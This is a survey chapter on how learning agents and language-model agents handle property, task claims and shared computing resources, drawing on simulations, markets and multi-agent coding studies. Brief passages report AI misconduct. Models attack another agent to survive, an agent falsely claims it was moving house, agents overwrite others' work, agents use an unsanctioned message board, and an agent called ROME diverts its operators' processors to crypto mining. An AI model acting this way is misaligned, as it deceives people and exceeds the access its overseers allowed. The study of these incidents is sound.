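The agents in these simulations mostly followed fixed rules. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent instead starts by acting more or less at random and gradually does more of whatever brings it reward. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) put twelve such agents in a field of apples. At each step, a missing apple had a 10 percent chance of growing back if more than four apples were close by, a 1 percent chance if one or two were, and no chance if none were. If an agent ate every apple in a patch, none grew back there until the game restarted.

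Nobody owned the apples, but any agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps. At first the agents acted at random and left plenty of apples. After about 900 games, they harvested so well that the apples could not grow back fast enough. At the low point, they stripped the field by about halfway through a game and collected less than half as many apples as they had at first. After about 1,500 games, they began firing at each other over the last apples, and later they fired even when apples were plentiful. The harvest then recovered to slightly above its original level.

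The harvest recovered because some agents were always out of the game, leaving fewer to pick apples. No agent had learned to respect another's share. Someone looking only at the size of the harvest might have thought that the agents had developed a system of property.

The agents also used the beam more than was good for the group, much as the parties in the contest models devote too much to fighting. After 3,000 games, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, so in equilibrium all twelve would use it. But the group would have collected the most if seven had not used it.

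Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the field, where the apples kept growing back. The other eleven stripped the rest of the field. The agent with the beam also collected more apples than the others.

This matches Demsetz's argument about beavers, since an agent that alone controls a patch bears the loss if it picks too much. However, the researchers gave one agent the power to exclude the others, and the other eleven had no way to fight back. The agent held its territory by force, and nothing suggests that the others accepted its claim as rightful. The experiment is good evidence that exclusive control can lead a learning agent to conserve a resource, but much weaker evidence about whether equally strong agents would grant one another such control.

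In another experiment, all the agents had the beam, but the layout of the field varied. When walls enclosed a region with a single entrance, the first agent that learned to guard the entrance took most of the apples. Other agents eventually caught up if the map had equally productive regions, but they never did if one region was richer than the rest. If the regions had several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage. A password that controls a whole service resembles a single entrance, so the first agent to get it might keep control of the service in the same way.

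### Trade with and without the possibility of theft

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a world where agents could trade but not steal. Half the agents were good at producing apples but got more reward from eating bananas, and the other half were the reverse. An agent could offer, for example, one apple for two bananas. When two nearby agents made compatible offers, the program swapped their fruit instantly, so neither could take the other's fruit without giving its own in return.

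The agents learned to specialise and trade. When fruit became scarcer or more plentiful, prices mostly moved as economics textbooks predict. In some settings, a few agents worked as merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive.

Trade depended heavily on the instant swap. In other versions, agents could only drop fruit on the ground or hand it to a neighbour, who could leave without giving anything back. They tried these actions briefly and then stopped almost completely. The main reason may be that trade was hard to discover, rather than that agents feared theft. An agent had to give up fruit it could have eaten while a partner nearby happened to give up the other kind. This almost never happened by chance, so the agents had little opportunity to learn that trading benefited them.

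Trade was fragile even with the instant swap. When Johanson and colleagues removed a penalty for going hungry, agents ate their fruit at once and had almost nothing left to trade. Agents trained with an older learning method never learned to trade. If a simulation produces no trade or no property, the cause may be the learning method rather than the agents' incentives.

The agents in Garbus and Pollack's *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learned to trade food simply by putting it down and picking it up. Four agents collected fruits and greens, which grew on opposite sides of a map. Eating either food alone earned a reward of 0.1 per step, and eating both together earned 1. At night, agents lost reward for being in the dark, so they gathered around a campfire, where they had nothing else to do. They began to exchange food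 there after about 55,000 rounds of training.

In four of the five main trials, the agents split into two pairs. Each agent put half a unit of food on its own square, then swapped places with its partner and picked up what the partner had left. The program did not protect the food on the ground, but the distance between the squares gave each agent time to take its food back if its partner left none in return. When Garbus and Pollack took control of agents and made them cheat, the partner took back its food every time. The exchange resembles the mutual taking that Kimbrough saw among people, since each side picks up what the other gathered.

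The agents defended their food less well against outsiders. When Garbus and Pollack sent in an agent from the other pair, it took food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the intruder, while others did not trade when it was next to them. When the researchers kept the usual partners away, some agents traded normally with an agent from the other pair, but others did not trade at all. The agents had learned a routine with a particular partner, which is much narrower than a rule about possessions.

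In the fifth trial, two agents, Blue and Orange, gathered fruit from the same patch, while a third, Pink, had a whole patch of greens. Pink dropped some greens, which drew Orange away from Blue, and traded with Blue while Orange collected them. When Garbus and Pollack stopped Pink from dropping greens, Orange stood in the way of the trade and tried to grab the food.

Garbus and Pollack compare this to *tolerated theft*, in which a holder lets others take food because defending it isn't worth the effort. But Pink gave up the greens before anyone tried to take them, which looks at least as much like giving Orange food to stay away. The pattern appeared in 4 of 15 trials, a total that includes two later sets with unequal amounts of fruit and greens. The agents had no weapons and couldn't take what another was carrying, but Orange could still get food by threatening to spoil a trade. Protecting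 what agents hold may therefore not be enough if others can stop them from trading it.

### Rank instead of possession

In the hawk-dove game, also called Chicken, contestants can use any visible difference to decide who yields. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) had learning agents play the game when they could see only which opponent they faced. Neither agent held anything at the start of a meeting, so possession could not decide who yielded. A hawk that met a dove got 5, and the dove lost 2. Two doves got nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each.

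Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations of six agents. Each population settled into a ranking in which one member of each pair regularly played hawk and the other played dove. The rankings were arbitrary, and the 300 populations arrived at 248 different ones out of 32,768 possible. The program did not enforce these rankings, but a low-ranking agent that played hawk usually met another hawk and lost 10.

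The payoffs imply that agents that ignored who they were facing would settle into playing hawk 5 times in 13 and lose an average of 0.77 per meeting. In a strict rank order, agents gain 1.5 on average, but the top agent gets 5 every time and the bottom agent loses 2 every time, so the bottom agent is worse off than it would be with no order. It still yields because it would lose 10 by fighting. Under the bourgeois rule, by contrast, an agent that yields in one meeting may be the owner in a later one.

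The order depended on agents recognising each other. When Rachum and colleagues made identities harder to read, the differences in rank shrank. An order could also outlast the agents that started it. The researchers moved two experienced agents into a group with four untrained ones. After the untrained agents had learned by playing in this group, a median of 80 percent of the rankings among them matched those in the original population, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Newcomers can therefore learn an existing convention from a minority, which should somewhat reassure operators who add untrained agents to a running system. But agents from two populations with different orders might each expect the other to yield, and would then fight.

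### Language models and another agent's energy

The learning agents in these studies started with no knowledge of property, but agents built on large language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including contracts, crime stories and advice about sharing. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed such agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape. The agents used energy whether they moved or stayed still, and died when it ran out. They could give energy to others, or kill a nearby agent and take what it had. The program enforced no rights, and the prompts did not tell the agents to try to survive.

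In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used one unit per step, so an agent that killed the other could survive about 20 more steps. Masumori and Ikegami ran the test with their usual prompt and again with an added sentence to tell the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, usual prompt | Shared, usual prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
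|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami's figures give little support to their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each may come from as few as six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials with one prompt and one trial with the other, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

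Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the extra sentence about a game made GPT-4o attack less because its usual attacks reflected a real survival instinct. A simpler explanation is that a model continues whatever kind of story the prompt seems to start. In one trial, an agent that was about to kill the other sent the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." An instinct could have produced this message, but so could imitation of a film script, just as easily. Changing "attack and kill" to milder wording made little difference in preliminary tests, so the models were not sensitive to every change in the prompt.

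The biggest problem with using this experiment to study property is that an agent could take energy only by killing the holder. A model that refrained may have been unwilling to kill but indifferent to who held the energy. A better test would let agents take energy without harming the holder and vary who had it first.

Language models may have learned respect for possession from people. If they have picked up the human association that Sugden's explanation relied on, a possession convention could be easier to start among them. But an experiment in which they respected possession would then show only that they can apply a human convention to a new setting, as the Italian students did, not that agents can develop one on their own.

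### When rights are secure but trading rules differ

In other experiments, the agents' rights are secure from the start. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave language-model agents goods to trade and varied only the rules of exchange. No agent could steal, and the program carried out every agreed trade. In each market, four buyers valued one unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain is 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, reached when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs.

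| Rules of exchange | Share of the possible gain, average | Range across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Call market: everyone submits a sealed price, and the program matches them | 88.6% | 63.8–100% |
| Continuous double auction: agents arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5% | 35.2–89.1% |
| Posted offer: sellers name prices, buyers choose | 66.5% | 54.8–74.8% |
| Posted bid: buyers name prices, sellers choose | 66.2% | 51.1–85.8% |
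| Bilateral bargaining: random pairs make one proposal each | 56.4% | 33.2–81.0% |

The rules also affected how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers got 83.7 percent when sellers named the prices, but only 14.3 percent when buyers named them. In both cases, the side that named prices made such attractive offers that the other side got most of the gains.

Some of the loss in bilateral bargaining comes from random pairing. A buyer who values a unit at 50 can't make a deal with a seller whose cost is 65. Even if every pair that could gain from a trade made one, random pairing would produce only 84 percent of the possible gain on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 81 percent, so its pairs missed very little of the gain available to them. Yet it achieved only 35 percent in the continuous double auction, where GPT-5 achieved 89 percent. Testing these models under a single set of rules could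 easily lead to the wrong conclusion about which of them bargains well.

Demsetz argued that if bargaining cost nothing, resources would end up in much the same uses no matter who held the rights. Chupilkin's agents had secure rights and paid nothing to make an offer, but they still missed many worthwhile trades. Secure rights alone would therefore not ensure that agents put processors or quotas to good use, and whoever designs the exchange would have a large effect on the result. The exact percentages are less reliable, because Chupilkin used one set of values and costs, short prompts and only five rounds of trading, with no real money at stake.

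### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' real belongings. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed 69 of the company's employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and negotiated in the company's chat system, and closed deals without asking the employees. Afterwards the employees brought in what their agents had sold.

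Nobody disputed who owned what. Each item belonged to a known colleague, who had the right to sell it and had authorized an agent to do so. The agents could agree to bad deals, but they could not take an item without a deal. In the market whose deals counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and the employees exchanged goods based on the results of only one. In that version and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

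Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These gaps are substantial relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent was selling it and $38 when a Haiku agent was. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. The price estimates come only from completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they could overstate the advantage if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

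Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on its chance of selling. It also had no statistically significant effect on the prices the agent got, after adjusting for the higher asking prices of aggressive sellers. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions in this market, although a single sentence may have changed what GPT-4o did in Masumori and Ikegami's test. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one negotiated as a down-on-his-luck cowboy. Another explained a late reply by saying that it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a person online, which is another sign of how much these agents take from human writing.

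The setting was also unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers who worked together, Anthropic supplied the money, and no agent had a reason to deceive the others. It is hard to know how much larger the gaps would be among strangers who could gain by exploiting them.

Participants with the weaker model did not seem to notice that they had done worse. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, so it is not good evidence that they noticed. With only 28 people, though, the survey could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus. These participants also had a better chance of noticing than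 most users of agents would, because Anthropic had shown them the results of all four markets.

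## How deployed agents claim shared work and infrastructure

In Project Deal, everyone already knew who owned what. Agents that write software together start with no agreement about who does which task, so two of them may fix the same bug or undo each other's edits. Some developers have given them a rule much like respect for possession, in which the first agent to claim a task keeps it and the others pick something else.

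### A text file as a claim

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 of Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. No agent was in charge, and they had no channel for messaging each other. Each worked on its own copy of the code and uploaded its changes to a shared copy.

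To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file named after the task into a shared folder. Git, which tracks versions of the code, rejects an upload that doesn't build on the latest shared copy, so if two agents tried to claim the same task, the second found the first one's claim and had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its claim.

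Git determined only which agent held a claim. It would not have stopped an agent from working on a task another had claimed, so the arrangement also depended on the agents following their instructions.

The rule worked while there were plenty of separate tasks. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test. Once 99 percent of the tests passed, each could try to compile a different small program. The agents were like Lewis's herders, who all had enough land without taking a neighbour's.

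It failed when the agents turned to the Linux kernel, because compiling the kernel was one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help. An exclusive claim to the whole kernel would not have helped either, since it would have left 15 agents with nothing to do.

Carlini kept the rule but divided the task so that agents could find and fix different bugs in different files. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed to work, the fault was in that selection. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each worked on its own, and finding those pairs required another technique.

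### One lock for twenty agents

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had less success with claims. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes a system in which agents of equal status recorded their tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two of them from taking the same task. Agents held the lock for too long or never released it. Some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting. Lin's later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the figure at one to three agents and adds that more prompting did not help.

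Carlini's agents had a separate lock for each task, while Cursor's seem to have shared one lock on the whole list, which could explain much of the difference. Suppose an agent working alone finishes a task every 10 minutes and needs the list for 4 of those minutes. Only one agent can hold the list at a time, so a group of any size can finish at most one task every 4 minutes, or two and a half times what a single agent achieves. The operator also didn't charge agents for computing time, so they paid nothing to hold the lock.

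Cursor then tried *optimistic concurrency control*. Agents could read the list freely, but an agent's change failed if another agent had altered the list since it last looked. This reduced the waiting but not the confusion. Neither locking nor optimistic control suits agents that think slowly. *Position*, a presentation for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, points out that an agent may reason for seconds or minutes while others change what it has read. Holding a lock all that time would make the other agents wait, but without a lock the reasoning may be wasted. In one example, an agent writes code that uses a function while another agent renames that function, and the program fails even though each agent did its own job correctly.

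Cursor's agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so they worked for long periods without progress. Lin blames this on the lack of hierarchy, not the removal of the locks, because no agent was responsible for the hard problems. Claiming a task keeps other agents away from it but gives no agent a reason to take on a hard one, because agents don't keep what they produce as miners kept the gold from their claims.

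Cursor eventually replaced claims among equal agents with assigned responsibilities. In the final design, a planner agent sets the tasks and can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for that part. Workers complete each task on their own copies of the code and report to the planner that requested it. The system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 uploaded changes an hour. Workers still sometimes edited the same file, but Cursor accepted this because preventing every overlap would have made the system more complicated and less productive.

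Cursor also rewrote its prompts and chose different models for different roles, so its experience doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving up claims. Claims are still in use elsewhere. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead agent can assign tasks or let the others claim the next free one under a file lock. It advises users to give each agent a different set of files and warns that agents sometimes fail to mark a task as finished, which blocks any task that depends on it.

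### Locks and records of finished work

Agents can do the same job twice even when a lock works perfectly. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) simulated groups of up to 32 agents that chose tasks from a shared pool.

| Rule | Share of completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
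| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

A lock stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but once the first agent has finished and released the lock, a second can claim the task and do it again. A shared record of finished tasks lets the second agent see that the task is done and skip it. Carlini's agents had something close to such a record in their tests, because a test that already passed needed no more work.

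Locks alone did not always help, even in Sarkar's simulations. In a separate run with heavy competition for tasks, agents with locks alone repeated finished work 180 times, compared with 36 times for agents without coordination. They made 192 conflicting edits, compared with 104. Agents with locks and a shared record did best in both runs.

The agents were simple programs with fixed rules, and the tasks were abstract units rather than code, so the percentages are a poor guide to what language-model agents would do. Sarkar also built the coordination software that the simulations tested. The locks were advisory, so agents could ignore them, but the simulated agents always backed off when another agent held the lock. The results therefore don't show whether agents would respect a lock if they gained by breaking it. In simulations by Flentge and colleagues, a norm of respecting marks died out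 when agents could break it without penalty.

### Leases, expiry and enforced claims

Sarkar's locks were leases, so if an agent crashed while holding one, the lock expired and the task became free again. Nobody had to decide whether the agent had abandoned the task, unlike in the gold camps, where courts had to decide whether a holder had abandoned a claim.

When a lease expires, two agents can end up treating the same file as their own, as Gilbert's two butterflies did with a hilltop. Suppose agent A leases a file for ten minutes and then stalls. The lease lapses, and agent B leases the file and starts editing. Then A resumes and saves its old version over B's work. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system that prevents this with *fencing tokens*, numbers that rise with each new lease. If A's lease has number 7 and B's has number 8, the system rejects A's edit because its number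 is out of date.

Claim Plane also enforces its claims. Before an agent starts, it declares which files, or which parts of them, it will change. The system compares this claim with those of agents already at work, then lets the agent start, makes it wait or rejects the plan. All edits pass through a program that blocks any outside the agent's claim, though this works only if the agent has no other way to reach the files.

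Agents rarely know in advance exactly what they will need. An agent will hold up the others if it claims every file it might edit, much as agents did when each reserved enough memory for its peak demand, but it will be unable to finish its work if it claims too little. Nikolaev's system therefore divides a claim into two parts. *Committed* changes reserve files immediately. *Contingent* changes list files the agent may need but reserve nothing until the agent first tries to edit one. The system then checks for conflicts again and grants the extra claim only if it finds none.

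Nikolaev tried this on six pairs of coding tasks. When agents worked in parallel without claims, both tasks succeeded in two of the six pairs. When every planned change counted as committed, all six pairs succeeded, but the system never let two agents work at the same time. With contingent claims, three pairs could start in parallel, but only three of the six succeeded. Six pairs and a single run are too few to rank these methods, as Nikolaev acknowledges, but they illustrate how a safer rule can remove the whole advantage of having two agents.

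### Conflicts in public projects

Agents often contribute to public software projects through *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that wait for someone to merge them. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests and found that 79 percent were open at the same time as another in the same project. The study then took one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects and tried to merge the two sets of changes. Where the merge could run, 19.8 percent of pairs from the same agent product conflicted, compared with 41.7 percent from different products.

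The two groups of pairs came from different projects, which may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that agents from different companies get in each other's way more. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compared both kinds of pair within 60 projects. The rates were 28 and 43 percent, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.078).

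Xu and colleagues found that 27 percent of the conflicts in individual files arose because one agent had deleted a file that the other had changed. In another 15 percent, both agents had created the same file with different contents. These counts leave out cases like the renamed function, where the changes merge cleanly but the program fails.

Many conflicts would remain even if each agent had its own files. Subramanian and colleagues found that in 79 of 167 conflicts (47 percent), the two agents had not edited any of the same files. Pull requests can start from different versions of a project, so one may carry earlier changes to a file that the other agent has edited. A trial merge, which typically took 0.02 seconds, would detect these conflicts, but a list of claimed files would not. File claims can also miss duplicated work. Among 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles,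 80 percent had no edited file in common.

Claims that are too broad delay work unnecessarily. Only 7.4 percent of 577,045 pairs of pull requests that overlapped in time edited any of the same files, so a rule that let one agent work at a time would mostly hold up agents that would never have collided. Subramanian and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying the records of 97 projects. Handling pull requests strictly one at a time prevented every overlap in files but made the work take 167 percent longer in the median project. Delaying only those that a trained model predicted would overlap prevented 92 percent of overlaps and added 65 percent to the time.

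Agents' changes can also conflict with the project itself. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found such conflicts in 28 percent of 107,026 unmerged agent pull requests. The rate for all agent pull requests, including merged ones, may be quite different. In the sample, the rate rose from about 10 percent for pull requests that changed around 2 lines to nearly 30 percent for those that changed around 25. Agents therefore have a reason to make small changes, as Cursor's agents did.

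### One operator or several

Most of these agents worked for a single operator. An agent working on Carlini's compiler gained nothing by taking a task that another had claimed, so the project tested whether agents could coordinate, not whether they would respect a rival's claim. The same was true of Cursor's agents. On GitHub, 99.5 percent of overlapping pairs came from the same agent product, though not necessarily from the same person.

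*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to rivalry. Two agents received separate requests, as if from two programmers who did not know about each other. In the harder tasks, the requests called for conflicting changes to the same code, although one program could satisfy both. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied them 62 percent of the time. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, did so 16 percent of the time. The best of several ways of letting the agents exchange messages raised this to 32 percent.

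Taking turns worked better, with 54 percent success, but the second agent sometimes overwrote the first one's work. When it did, the first programmer's request passed its tests in 37 percent of runs, compared with 73 percent otherwise. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised overwriting from 15 to 30 percent of handovers. Transcripts suggest that agents with the history compared the other agent's edits with their own instructions and replaced edits they took to be mistakes. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as an existing part of the program and built on it.

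These agents thus do not leave work alone just because they know someone else made it. The history showed who made an edit but not what the other programmer had asked for, so an explicit claim with a reason might have protected the work better. Even in this experiment, neither agent gained anything from the other's failure.

Agents can also create their own markers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents on an unsanctioned message board used terms such as "owner" and "HOLD" to manage shared infrastructure, though they sometimes still came into conflict. Claims among agents also do not protect an operator from its own agent. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an agent that a team linked to Alibaba was training, diverted some of the team's processors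 to cryptocurrency mining without instruction.

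## Markets and fair-share rules for computing resources

Under a task lock, the first agent to claim a task keeps it, even if another agent needs it more urgently. An auction gives a resource to the highest bidder. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described an auction for computer time on Harvard's PDP-1, which only one person could use at a time. The price rose and fell with demand, and administrators could give important projects better access. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008), in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, know of no earlier market for computer time.

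People did the bidding in Sutherland's market. Twenty years later, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that programs should bid.

### Programs as owners and tenants

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) called their proposal *agoric*, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Every processor and block of storage has an owner, who charges programs for using it. Each program passes its costs on to the programs or people it serves, so the end user pays for everything. The prices are mainly meant to guide decisions. A programmer may have information that a central scheduler usually lacks, such as that a job can wait until tonight, and a high price gives the programmer a reason to delay it.

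Miller and Drexler thought computer science had already "reinvented the notion of property rights" when programmers began stopping one part of a program from altering another part's data. Processor time was still a commons under *round-robin* scheduling, which gives every process an equal turn. If two agents run one process each, each gets half the processor's time, but if one of them starts eight more, it gets 90 percent. In an agoric system, it would have to pay for the extra turns.

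A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, works out the rules for storage. Landlords own the space and charge rent set by auction. A program that others use earns fees and uses them to pay its rent. A program that nobody uses runs out of money, and the landlord evicts it. This would clear out zombie processes without anyone deciding whether they were abandoned. It would also remove programs on different companies' machines that keep one another in storage by each referring to the next. Each looks useful to the company that hosts it, but no money comes in from outside, so they all run out of money. However, if several programs depend on the same one, each has a reason to let the others pay that program's rent.

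When processor time is auctioned, a program that isn't running cannot raise its bid, so one that bids too little might never run. *Incentive Engineering* compares this problem to selling "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd" and proposes letting bids rise automatically. A bid that starts at 2 and rises by 1 every second will overtake a fixed bid of 10 after eight seconds.

Miller and Drexler did not expect programs to trade over everything, because negotiating and keeping accounts can cost more than a small transaction is worth. People form firms for the same reason, instead of trading with each other over every task. Agents that work for one operator might therefore follow instructions for sharing resources, as Cursor's planners and workers do, and trade only with outsiders.

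### Spawn

Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built a working market of this kind, *Spawn*, at Xerox. It auctioned slices of processor time on idle workstations, often a minute long, in *sealed-bid second-price auctions*, where bidders cannot see one another's bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a slice is worth 8 to agent A, 5 to agent B and 3 to agent C, and each bids what the slice is worth to it. A wins and pays 5, the second-highest bid, for a gain of 3. If A had bid 6, it would still have paid 5, and if it had bid 4, it would have lost the slice to B. C could win by bidding 9, but it would then pay 8 for something worth 3 to it. Each agent does best by bidding its true value, so it doesn't need to guess what the others will do. If only one agent bids, it pays nothing.

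In Spawn, the winner had the machine to itself for the whole slice. When the slice ended, the running task had a right of first refusal, so it could stay if it paid the going price. That condition makes the right a weaker protection than a possession convention gives. The right mattered a good deal because Spawn could not restart a task it had ended or move it to another machine.

Each application received money at a steady rate. A manager program divided the money among subtasks, whose own managers could divide it further. No manager could create money, so splitting an application into 100 subtasks instead of two gave it no more to spend. Starting extra processes therefore brought no advantage, although it would have under round-robin scheduling. Applications spread to more machines when prices were low and used fewer when prices rose.

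Waldspurger and colleagues tested Spawn with large simulations that split easily into independent parts. On up to nine machines, Spawn completed about 90 percent of the work that the same machines could have done without it. Applications received processor time roughly in proportion to their funding. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three applications with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. In a real network of six machines, a new application with 70 percent of the funding received about 60 percent of the time, after waiting two and a half minutes for its first slice.

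In a repeated auction for processor time among three bidders with incomes of $1, $2 and $3 per round, the price averaged $6, the sum of their incomes, but kept swinging between $3 and $8. A calculation in which each agent bids all its money and the winner pays the second-highest bid shows how this can happen. In one round, the agents hold $2, $8 and $7, so the second agent wins and pays $7. After the next round of income, they hold $3, $3 and $10, and the price drops to $3. Incomes and the supply of processor time are unchanged, and the price falls only because the second agent has just spent most of its savings.

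Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that dividing the processor continuously in proportion to income would be simpler, and would give these three agents a sixth, a third and a half of it. This rule uses the same formula as the simplest contest success function, with money in place of fighting effort. Unlike fighting effort, which is lost, the money goes to the processor's owner, who can spend it again. Lai, Huberman and Fine later built a market around an algorithm they called Auction Share, and their preliminary results in *Tycoon* showed high fairness with little delay.

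### Sharing without prices

A fair-share rule doesn't require money. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) designed one in *Dominant Resource Fairness* for jobs that need several resources at once. Their presentation, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, starts with a simpler case in which three users share a single processor. If one user wants no more than 20 percent, that user gets 20 percent and the other two get 40 percent each.

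An equal share is less obvious when there are several resources. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of agent B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. Each of A's tasks therefore takes one ninth of the processors and two ninths of the memory, so memory is A's *dominant resource*, meaning the resource it needs the largest fraction of. Each of B's tasks takes a third of the processors and an eighteenth of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors.

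The rule gives each agent an equal share of its own dominant resource. If A runs *x* tasks and B runs *y*, then 2*x*/9 = *y*/3, so *y* is two thirds of *x*. The processors run out first, when *x* + 3*y* = 9, so A runs three tasks and B runs two. A holds 12 of the 18 GB and B holds 6 of the 9 processors, so each has two thirds of its dominant resource.

An agent that exaggerates its needs under this rule hurts itself. If A claimed 6 GB per task, each task would seem to take a third of the memory, and A would get enough for only 2.25 tasks. A market in which both agents had equal budgets would use all the memory, but B could raise its output from 1.64 tasks to 1.8 by claiming to need 2 GB per task. (These figures assume that agents can run fractions of a task.)

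The rule's main weakness is that it ignores urgency. An agent with a deadline in ten minutes gets the same share as one that could wait until next week. An administrator can give some users more weight, but *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out that no fixed set of weights will suit needs that change over time. If users choose their own weights, they will always ask for the highest. Administrators who set the weights by hand spend a lot of time on it and make mistakes.

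Fair-share rules are also vulnerable to false names. If A registered as two agents in the example, it would get 4.15 tasks instead of 3, and B would fall from 2 to 1.38. In a market, an agent that splits its budget between two names cannot buy any more than before, unless each new account comes with its own money.

### Users who learn the rules

AuYoung and colleagues ran two auctions in which researchers paid in virtual currency. One of them, Bellagio, sold shares of processors on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. It drew 23 bids in about six months before its designers took it offline in the summer of 2005. Users could get processor time on PlanetLab without bidding, and the extra share they could win was rarely worth the trouble. Demsetz's inequality would predict so few bids, since the gain from exclusive rights was smaller than the effort of obtaining them.

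Mirage sold time on 148 wireless sensors in the ceiling of an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. Researchers could use the sensors only through Mirage, and they made 322 bids in the first six months. The amounts individual users bid per sensor-hour varied over four orders of magnitude. If users bid roughly honestly, the urgency of their work varied enormously, and equal shares would not have reflected those differences.

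Some users found ways to exploit the auction. The program filled the schedule with the bids that offered the most per sensor-hour, and winners paid what they had bid. One user offered 1,590 units for 97 sensors for 32 hours, or 0.51 per sensor-hour. A rival wanted the same 97 sensors for 4 hours and split the request into three bids. It offered 130 for 40 of the sensors, or 0.81 per sensor-hour, which put that bid first. The request for all 97 no longer fitted, so the rival got the other 57 sensors with bids of 5 and 1. Altogether it paid 136 for 388 sensor-hours, or 0.35 each, which is less than the losing user had offered. (AuYoung and colleagues put the losing offer at 0.0512, but their own figures imply 0.51.)

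Users who wanted short bookings had another advantage. Before a conference deadline, researchers booked the sensors for the full three days that the auction covered, and new hours became available only as time passed. Someone who wanted two hours could book them before four hours in a row became free. No request for more than two hours succeeded during these periods, regardless of how much the user offered. The designers fixed this by changing how far ahead bookings could start and end.

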